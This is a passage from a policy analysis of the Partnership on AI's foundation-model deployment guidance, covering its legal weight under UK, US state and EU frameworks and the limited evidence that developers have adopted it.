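HSE rates procedures low because they work only if people follow them. A guard on a circular saw protects a worker who has forgotten her training, but a warning notice doesn't. For a foundation model, the closest equivalent to a guard might be removing instructions for growing viruses from the training data, so that the model never learns them. Terms of use that forbid making weapons are more like the notice. PAI recommends both kinds of measure but relies more on rules like these, because developers don't yet have many reliable engineering controls.

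HSE doesn't normally accept less protection than good practice would give, and a company that prefers another method has to show that the risks are no greater. If an AI regulator recognized PAI's baseline as good practice in this way, providers that skipped it would have to explain why.

The baseline might not be enough for the most dangerous models. HSE warns that companies may have to go beyond good practice in high-hazard situations, where one event could harm large numbers of people and the written good practice doesn't fully cover the circumstances. The company must then look for other ways to reduce the risk and do whatever is reasonably practicable. When the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that good practice may not exist for some hazards that HSE regulates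 through safety cases. A provider whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would be in a similar position, so the safety case that PAI treats as optional would probably matter more to a regulator like HSE than the rest of the guidance.

HSE expects good practice to change as technology improves and people learn more about a hazard, which counts against a text that PAI hasn't revised since November 2024. But regulators fall behind too. HSE (2025) was still reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, which had only minor updates in 2003.

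### "Industry-consensus best practices" in California and New York

California's SB 53 is the main American law that refers to voluntary texts. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

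This duty is light because the developer must describe its approach but doesn't have to adopt any particular text. It could probably satisfy the clause by listing the documents it consulted. The duty to comply with the published framework is stronger. If a developer included PAI's practice of notifying partners about critical incidents in its framework, it would be legally required to notify them. This is the simplest way for the PAI guidance to gain legal force in California, but it depends entirely on the developer choosing to include the guidance in its framework.

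The clause doesn't define "industry-consensus", so it's unclear whether a text drafted with civil society qualifies. If the phrase means practices that most companies accept, whoever wrote them down, one would have to assess the PAI guidance practice by practice. Red-teaming by outsiders would probably qualify, because companies have also promised it elsewhere. A living wage for data workers probably wouldn't, and it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that the law covers. PAI's working group included eight company employees, but this would be weak evidence of consensus, given PAI's disclaimer about their employers' views.

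The phrase could also mean a consensus reached by the industry itself. In that case, reports from the Frontier Model Forum would easily qualify, but the PAI guidance might not.

Both readings favor texts that companies like. If a charity persuaded a mixed group to include a provision that every developer opposed, the text would be more independent, but that provision could not be an industry consensus. Authors who want to ask more of companies have a better chance with "national standards", because a body such as NIST can adopt a practice before most companies follow it. The Berkeley profile, which adapts NIST's framework, is closer to that route than the PAI guidance is.

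New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same words. The bill text on the New York State Senate's website requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same three kinds of source, so a New York framework should at least give more detail on them. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to clarify which texts count.

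Texas offers companies a clearer benefit. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks. PAI could argue that its guidance qualifies because its contributors come from several countries, but a company's lawyers would hardly rely on that argument when they could choose NIST's profile, which the law names.

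### California's SB 813

California came close to giving multistakeholder bodies much more power. In spring 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" certify AI products. His office described them as nonprofit panels whose safety standards would be public and voluntary.

Companies had a strong reason to volunteer, because if a certified product injured someone, the company could escape liability unless it had acted intentionally. The state's attorney general would choose the MROs after considering, among other things, their independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

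The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff illustrated the problem with a hypothetical company that notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the software's developer for negligence. The staff also warned that MROs competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Consumer and child-advocacy groups opposed the bill for similar reasons and because it would give a government job to private bodies.

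On the other side, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected because they feared that the MROs would leave out industry's views. Despite the word "multistakeholder" in their name, MROs were meant to be independent of AI companies. PAI might have struggled to qualify because it has corporate donors and directors.

McNerney then changed the bill several times:

| Version | Who would assess AI | Effect in court | Civil society's role |
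|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MROs | Near-complete defence for certified products | No guaranteed seats; each MRO would report on civil society's representation |
| May 2025 | MROs | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence could overturn | As before |
| June 2026 | Auditors, under standards from a seven-member state commission | No liability merely for failing to meet a standard | One seat on the commission, and another for workers' interests |
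| As signed, September 2026 | "Independent verification organizations" that a state agency approves | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case | The agency may consult it |

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version of the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the version with a commission. Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include MROs, a commission or a defence for certified products.

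The new law instead requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what qualifies an auditor for state approval. Developers may hire an approved auditor but don't have to, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result of its assessment.

Civil society no longer has a guaranteed place, though companies still do. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, some of whom might come from charities. It must also consult "as appropriate with any of" nine kinds of people and organisations. The list includes consumer, labour and civil-society groups, but the agency could comply without consulting any of them.

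Existing guidance could still be considered under another provision. When setting its criteria for auditors, the agency must consider standards and best practices from governments, standards bodies, auditors, AI companies and "other independent experts with relevant expertise". PAI could present itself as one of these experts, but its guidance is mostly about what providers should do and contains very little about what makes an evaluator competent.

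The law's rule about courts is probably its most useful part for understanding legal weight. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this. A company also can't be held liable solely for not meeting a standard, so the law gives the standards some weight as evidence without making them compulsory.

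The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on the same day as a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

An Illinois bill, SB 315, would require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". By July 2026, the state legislature had passed the bill and the governor had signalled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Virginia has set aside $25,000 to study independent verification organisations, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

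In a letter about AB 1405, California business groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. A multistakeholder group such as the Partnership on AI could write those standards, but they would have to be much more precise than its 2023 guidance.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU let outside groups help write the Code of Practice, which has legal effect. The Code explains how companies that provide general-purpose models can fulfil their duties under the EU AI Act. In November 2024, the Partnership on AI wrote that the European AI Office had invited model providers, downstream developers, civil-society bodies and academics to contribute to drafts prepared by independent experts. Drafting was due to finish in April 2025, but the European Commission didn't publish the final Code until July.

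PAI called this a multistakeholder approach similar to its own. However, the experts wrote the Code, so it is better described as official guidance with outside input. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, which made the process far more open than PAI's working group of 15.

PAI advised the AI Office to revise the Code regularly, to vary its requirements by type of model and release, and to cover adapters, hosting services and application developers as well as providers. The last suggestion had little chance of being adopted, because the Act's duties for these models fall on providers. PAI's timeline records that it contributed to drafting the Code in 2025, but not what it proposed or whether the experts accepted it.

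In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the experts had held separate workshops for model providers, while most other participants had far fewer chances to argue their case. There is a reasonable argument for such meetings, since only providers know whether a proposed test is practical. But a company that can explain its objections directly to the person drafting the text has more influence than a charity that can only comment on a draft.

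Companies that signed the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, until formal European standards replace it. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties and must show compliance another way. Similarly, companies may depart from HSE's Approved Codes of Practice but must prove that their own method is good enough. A provider that followed all 22 of PAI's guidelines but ignored the Code would still have to persuade the AI Office that it had met each of the Act's requirements.

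### Where officials mention the PAI guidance

The clearest official mention of the guidance is in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Partnership on AI's entry describes the guidance as a framework for model providers. A disclaimer says that neither the OECD nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools listed. The listing helps people find the guidance, but a company couldn't use it to show that any government thinks the guidance is adequate.

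The Partnership on AI (PAI) reports in its timeline that several US bodies, including NIST and the telecommunications agency NTIA, cited its policy work in 2024. The timeline doesn't name the citing documents or the PAI work they cited. NTIA may have cited the letter PAI sent it that year about open models. The timeline is more specific for other years. For 2022, for example, it lists a citation of ABOUT ML, a PAI project on documenting machine-learning systems, in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Officials sometimes use PAI's work, but these citations are weak evidence that they have relied on its deployment guidance.

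A citation in a NIST document would show only that its writers found something useful in the guidance. NIST would endorse the guidance by telling developers to follow it, and PAI doesn't claim that NIST has done so.

NIST has also written its own guidance on misuse of foundation models, AI 800-1. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society both belonged to NIST's consortium on AI safety, but they thought the first draft was too narrow because it excluded bias and discrimination. They asked NIST to tell developers to consult social scientists, public-health experts and advocacy groups as well as technical experts. Citing fake sexual images, which mostly target women and LGBTQ people, they argued that a developer who ignores discrimination may protect the wrong people.

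PAI already asks providers to pay attention to vulnerable communities. But when a law refers to "national standards", a NIST document will probably gain legal weight before anything from PAI does, even if the NIST document covers fewer of the people a model might harm.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

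No charity, university or union signed the accord. As with the commitments of July 2023, the government dealt directly with companies. Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had staff in PAI's working group, so they have experience working with civil society, but the White House didn't make such experience a condition of the accord.

The accord has one advantage over the PAI guidance in that each company's chief publicly made promises on its behalf, while PAI's contributors made no commitments. This could matter under consumer law, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public. The commission might have a case against a signatory that advertised outside audits but never hired an auditor. It might also have one against a company that falsely claimed to follow the PAI guidance, but that claim would be much harder to disprove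 because so much of the guidance depends on the company's own judgement.

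## How widely has the PAI guidance been adopted?

Large developers already do some of what the Partnership on AI (PAI) recommends, but there is little public evidence that they do it because of PAI's guidance. PAI measured their practices in 2025 and again in 2026. Both times it focused on what developers disclose after releasing a model, which is less than half of what the guidance covers, and it did not record the reasons for their practices.

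### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence that companies use a voluntary text can range from praise for the text to an inspection of their practices. This table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What exists for the PAI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Someone likes the text | Endorsements from ten people with past or present roles at PAI; GitHub's praise for the 2024 report on open models |
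| Citation | Someone has read it and found a use for it | An entry in the OECD's catalogue; a NIST citation of a related PAI report |
| Formal pledge | A company has promised to follow it | Companies helped to write it, but doing so involved no promise |
| Matching practice | A company does what it recommends | Some examples in PAI's progress reports and an outside index |
| Attributed practice | A company does so because of the text | PAI's progress reports don't ask about companies' reasons |
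| Verified compliance | An outsider has checked | PAI has no procedure for checking |

Citations are weaker evidence of adoption than they look. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), a NIST report cited PAI's 2025 progress report, which describes how little developers disclose about their models after release. NIST may have cited it to show that developers were not following PAI's recommendations.

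A company could sign a pledge without following the guidance. Even an inspection wouldn't show why a company had acted. For example, an auditor could confirm from payroll records that a contractor pays data workers a living wage, but not know whether PAI, a union or a local law was responsible.

Practices that match the guidance may also predate it, since the Partnership on AI recommends existing formats such as model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits.

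### The 2025 progress report

PAI published its first progress report on developers' practices in 2025. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya looked at what 12 providers collected and shared about the effects of their models after release. Seven of them, including Meta, Mistral and IBM, offered open models, and five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered restricted access.

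PAI used a working group of 18 organisations and a workshop for industry, civil society and academia to decide what to measure. It chose four practices and broke them down into smaller processes. Pratt and Tanjaya then searched public documents for signs that each provider had adopted each process, and asked the providers to correct mistakes and add information. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond.

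They rated a process "low" if one to three providers had adopted it, "medium" for four to six, and "high" for seven or more. These were the ratings for November 2024:

| Practice | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; watermarks or identifiers | Usage statistics by place, sector or purpose; information on products built with the model | | |
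| Enable and share research on societal impact | | Reports on labour, on the environment and on synthetic content | Research access for outsiders | Committing money or staff to studying impacts |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Systematic reports of AI incidents to a third party | Summaries of incidents and violations | Monitoring for incidents; monitoring for violations | |
| Share user feedback | | Explaining what happens after feedback; incentives to give it | Summaries of feedback | Explaining how to give feedback |

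Eleven of the 17 ratings are "none" or "low". Pratt and Tanjaya did not rate an 18th process, surveys of how people use models, because providers may not be mainly responsible for it.

Providers were much better at collecting information than at sharing it. Several monitored their models for abuse, for example, but few published even a summary of what they found. A provider that caught thousands of people trying to write scam emails with its chatbot would know which tricks worked and which filters failed, but most of the banks and rival providers that could use that information would never see it.

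The gap between PAI's advice and what companies do is clearest in incident reporting. PAI asks for incident reports and was a founding partner of the AI Incident Database, which collects them, but Pratt and Tanjaya found no provider that systematically reported AI incidents to a third party.

Providers with restricted access did have uniform ways to report software security flaws, following the established cybersecurity practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. An engineer would therefore know where to report a chatbot that leaked passwords, but might not know where to report one that encouraged self-harm.

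Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only where companies had business reasons to adopt a practice. Their example is asking for user feedback, which companies can use to train their models. One of the two "high" ratings is for explaining how users can give feedback. Companies would probably do this even if PAI didn't exist, so the high rating isn't good evidence that they adopted its guidance.

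The ratings also don't reflect how well providers carried out a process, so a provider with a crude abuse filter counts the same as one with a large investigations team. "Low" includes processes that providers had adopted only in part, so a company that published its total usage but not the countries or purposes involved might get little credit. The "medium" rating for summaries of user feedback is hard to reconcile with Pratt and Tanjaya's comment that providers don't typically offer such summaries.

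### Most of the guidance is outside PAI's measurements

Pratt and Tanjaya built mainly on PAI's guideline about transparency reports and its societal-impact guidelines. Their processes correspond to at most nine of the 22 guidelines: monitoring, incident reporting, transparency reports, third-party inspection, labour sourcing, feedback, environmental impacts, synthetic content and labour-market risks.

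The other 13 include all the work that PAI recommends before release, so the progress report doesn't show whether providers follow PAI's advice on red-teaming, external evaluation, security or pre-systems cards. The report also leaves out human rights due diligence and, to keep its scope manageable, decommissioning.

PAI had a reasonable argument for focusing on the period after release. Governments and companies had already put a lot of effort into pre-release testing, and Pratt and Tanjaya considered documentation of that stage better established. But this means PAI measured the part of its guidance that companies were least likely to be following. Overall adoption could be higher than the ratings suggest, even if many of the other practices originated with companies.

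### Why providers share so little

Providers don't always have the information that PAI wants them to share. Meta, for example, learns little about how people use the Llama models it releases. The developers who build products with the models know more, but privacy rules and competition may stop them from sharing what they know. Pratt and Tanjaya also describe "finger-pointing", in which each organisation thinks documentation is someone else's job.

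Other reasons relate more to the providers' interests. A company that publishes its incidents may attract lawsuits, and one that publishes detailed usage data may help its rivals. Pratt and Tanjaya accept that a low rating could mean either that a practice is infeasible or that providers are unwilling to adopt it.

Pratt and Tanjaya found little adoption so far of PAI's 2024 advice on incident and transparency reporting for open models. If providers can't see how people use these models, PAI could help by developing better methods for collecting that information. Pratt and Tanjaya suggested more research on how to do this without invading users' privacy. If providers can see how the models are used but don't want to tell anyone, clearer guidance won't change much.

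Less than two years after PAI published the first version of its voluntary guidance, they also concluded that governments may need to make rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. They pointed to the EU's rules for online platforms and search engines, which have successfully required companies to publish data such as usage by country. They recommended that governments commit money and staff to monitoring by September 2025, draw up plans for incident monitoring by March 2026, and start monitoring the use of the riskiest models by March 2027.

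### The 2026 report

PAI repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 13 providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Ten were also in the 2025 report. PAI dropped Inflection and the research project BigCode, and added Amazon and two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

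Pratt and Tanjaya kept the same four practices, divided them into 19 processes, and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. This time Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates the progress of "practice leaders" separately from that of the rest of the field:

| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
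| Enable and share research on societal impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because the two results tables on PAI's web page give different ratings there, though they match on everything else. "Limited" fits slightly better with PAI's comment that the rest of the field "often lags" in sharing information, but that comment covers all four practices, so it isn't conclusive.

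The scale also differs from the one used in 2025, which measured how many providers had adopted a process. The new ratings describe progress between 2025 and 2026. Most providers could therefore still be sharing very little usage information despite "significant" progress, especially since the starting point was so low.

PAI's detailed findings are more informative than the ratings. Providers that host their own models can now study how people use them without compromising users' privacy. They have published more about which jobs AI may affect, including risks to entry-level workers. They report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public still doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are.

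US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, which may explain why this is the exception. Providers also voluntarily disclose some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. The same differences appeared in 2025, when companies had better systems for software flaws than for other problems.

Partnership on AI found that, for open models, scientific and policy guidance on reporting impacts is hard to implement, and that this reduces reporting. Its own 2024 advice on open models is one of the attempts to solve this problem.

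PAI also noticed that providers increasingly share information privately, partly because recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage it. A provider that told a regulator about every serious incident would meet PAI's baseline on notification, but researchers who rely on public sources would not know. PAI's public ratings may therefore underestimate adoption of the guidelines that allow private disclosure, although they fairly measure what the public can learn.

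### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures some of the same things without relying on PAI. It scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models, including training data, computing power, usage and impact. The score doesn't measure whether a model is safe or works well.

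The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers added questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring, so a company could have published the same information in 2024 and 2025 and received a lower score. They also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

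PAI's 2026 report describes progress, while the index shows a decline, but the two don't necessarily conflict. PAI also covered later months and reported separately on the leading companies, whose improvements would count for less in an average. The index includes subjects, such as training data, that PAI's progress reports mostly leave out.

Comparing companies' scores is a rough test of whether working on the guidance made them more open. IBM, which hosted PAI's first workshop on the guidance and had an employee in the working group, scored 95. xAI and Midjourney, which had no one in the group, scored lowest, with 14 each. These three scores are what one would expect if taking part in PAI's work had an effect.

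The rest of the ranking is weaker evidence of PAI's influence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had staff in the working group but finished in the middle, as did Amazon, which helped to found PAI but wasn't in the group. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies with this business model are considerably more transparent. A bank that buys a model to handle loan applications will ask questions about it that someone using a free chatbot won't. IBM may therefore be open because its customers insist on it, and it may have joined PAI's work because it was already open.

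Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also tend to score slightly higher. That could reflect the Code's influence, or open companies may have been more willing to sign. Crediting PAI with the difference would raise the same problem.

PAI asks providers to report, before or at release, how they tested a model, what they found and what the tests missed. Developers of frontier models rarely publish results from responsible AI tests, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This suggests that many don't follow PAI's advice on reporting, though they may still run the tests.

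### Subjects that company texts leave out

PAI's influence should be easiest to detect on pay for data workers, human rights and the environment, but the evidence there is not encouraging. Companies' own guidance contains little or nothing on most of these subjects, so a company that followed PAI's advice on them would have had fewer other sources for the idea.

Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The ten included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all had staff in PAI's working group. Google publishes company-wide environmental reports, but readers can't use them to compare the electricity use of two models.

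Environmental disclosure is difficult to standardise, which gives the companies some excuse. The Partnership on AI found that providers that report environmental impacts do so in different ways, and called for common standards. One provider might count only the final training run, while another also counts failed experiments and data centre cooling, and so looks worse despite being more honest.

PAI's request for a living wage is even harder for outsiders to check. Pratt and Tanjaya rated reporting on labour impacts "low" in 2025, and in 2026 PAI found that providers had published no research on worker abuse or on how they source their labour. Some providers may require their contractors to pay a living wage without having published evidence of it.

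Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reports that speakers at PAI's partner forum in July 2026 said the UN principles behind PAI's human rights guideline still work well, but many companies haven't formally committed to them. Enforcement is inconsistent even among companies that have. The remark was about companies in general, so it doesn't show what any particular model provider does.

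Participants can also influence their companies without leaving a trace in documents. An employee in the working group might have heard a researcher describe the working conditions of data labellers, then persuaded a manager to change a contract. The company would have had no reason to mention PAI in that contract. Interviewing participants would find such cases better than searching companies' policies for PAI's name, although participants might exaggerate their own effect.

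### Usage reports and safety cases

PAI's favourite example of good practice is Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with the company's Claude model to study the effects of AI on jobs and the economy. PAI's guidance could have influenced the Index, because PAI had recommended that providers publish periodic reports of aggregated usage information before the Index appeared, and Anthropic had an employee in PAI's working group.

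Anthropic's Economic Index isn't enough to establish that the company adopted PAI's guidance. An AI company has its own reasons to study how customers use its product, and a report on how widely people use it at work is also good publicity. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises the index, noting that Anthropic shared the data without giving up its competitive advantage, and also praises Meta's research on the carbon footprint of AI. PAI doesn't claim that either company acted on its guidance, and it calls both examples "the exception and not the rule".

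In this case, the clearest influence runs from Anthropic to PAI, which now presents Anthropic's reports as an example for other providers to build on. If another provider adopted the same practice, it could be following Anthropic, PAI or both.

Safety cases, the written safety arguments that PAI recommended in 2023, raise the same difficulty. A developer that in 2026 called for safety cases before training would match PAI's advice closely. But the 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* also recommended them, and regulators such as HSE were using them for industrial hazards long before anyone applied them to foundation models. A developer might also adopt the idea after a serious incident without having read any guidance on AI.

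A reference to PAI in the developer's text would be the most direct evidence of a connection, though the developer could have added it as a courtesy after making the decision. It would also help to know whether staff had discussed safety cases before October 2023, and who had suggested them. Companies usually record their reasons for a change in emails and meeting notes that they don't publish.

The pre-systems card would be a better marker of adoption than the safety case, because the term is unusual and PAI's version has specific contents. If a developer published a document with that name before starting its research, it would probably have got the idea from PAI. A plan under another name would still be a much closer match than a general promise to be careful if it covered the same subjects as PAI's card.

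### Pledges and case studies for synthetic media

The evidence of adoption is stronger for another PAI text, the Synthetic Media Framework (formally Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media), which covers how organisations should create and share AI-generated media. The framework has named supporters, and PAI has published case studies of organisations in several industries putting it into practice, as Pratt and Tanjaya note.

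A named supporter has at least told the public which text it intends to follow. A case study also connects a particular decision with that text. For example, a broadcaster might describe how it used AI to disguise a source's voice, which kinds of label it considered, and why it chose to tell viewers at the start of the programme. Readers could then judge whether the broadcaster had applied the framework or merely mentioned it.

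Organisations choose what to describe in such case studies, so embarrassing failures are unlikely to appear. The case studies are still better evidence of adoption than a match between a company's practice and a guideline, because the company itself says the two are connected. An outside group could also check part of the account by looking at the published media.

Companies probably find it easier to explain their decisions publicly when the subject is synthetic media. Media companies want audiences to trust them, and everyone can already see a decision to label a video. A company explaining why it released a foundation model would have to discuss test results, security weaknesses and disagreements among its staff, and its lawyers would worry that an injured person might use the document in a lawsuit.

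Companies have agreed to appear in PAI's case studies on other sensitive subjects. PAI's *Resource Library* lists studies, published in June 2026, of how IBM and the services company EXL gather employees' feedback on AI. IBM would suit a case study of the deployment guidance because it helped with the text, publishes open models and already discloses more than its rivals. PAI could ask it to choose one model, list the guidelines that applied, and say which ones changed what it did.

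A pledge or case study does not oblige a company to keep following the guidance. Participants at PAI's July forum discussed a writers' guild that negotiated protections against AI through collective bargaining. PAI described this as the kind of outcome it has tried to support with its guidance on AI and jobs. A union can complain when an employer breaks its contract, but data workers cannot enforce PAI's deployment guidance.

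### The Global AI Progress Hub

PAI will next try to measure what organisations do through the Global AI Progress Hub, which it announced on 6 July during a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations from different sectors will use the Hub to record their work to make AI trustworthy, their progress and the effects of that work. The public should be able to use it in spring 2027. PAI also plans to track actions that governments and others promise at international summits.

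An annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress* will assess this information. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof", which fairly describes PAI's own guidance. PAI calls the report independent and says a multistakeholder community will guide its method. But PAI leads both the guidance and the report, and partners help pay for them, so the report may assess organisations that fund it.

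PAI names two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI for middle powers by the think tank New America. Neither is a model provider, and PAI hasn't described the Hub as a way to track its deployment guidance. The Hub could still provide some evidence of adoption if developers take part, but PAI would need to ask them which text prompted each action, when they started, and what they were doing before. Otherwise, a company could enter its existing red-teaming programme, and PAI would have another practice that matches the guidance without knowing whether the guidance prompted it.

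PAI would also need a way to check the entries. It could ask for a contract clause showing what data workers earn, or let an outside researcher confirm that a company reports its incidents to a database. The July announcement promises a "verified" baseline of good practice but doesn't specify who will verify it.

A developer with poor practices can also stay out of a voluntary, self-reported register, which makes the average of the remaining entries look better. Pratt and Tanjaya avoided this problem in PAI's 2025 report by rating the field with public information about all 12 providers, including the four that didn't respond to PAI's questions.
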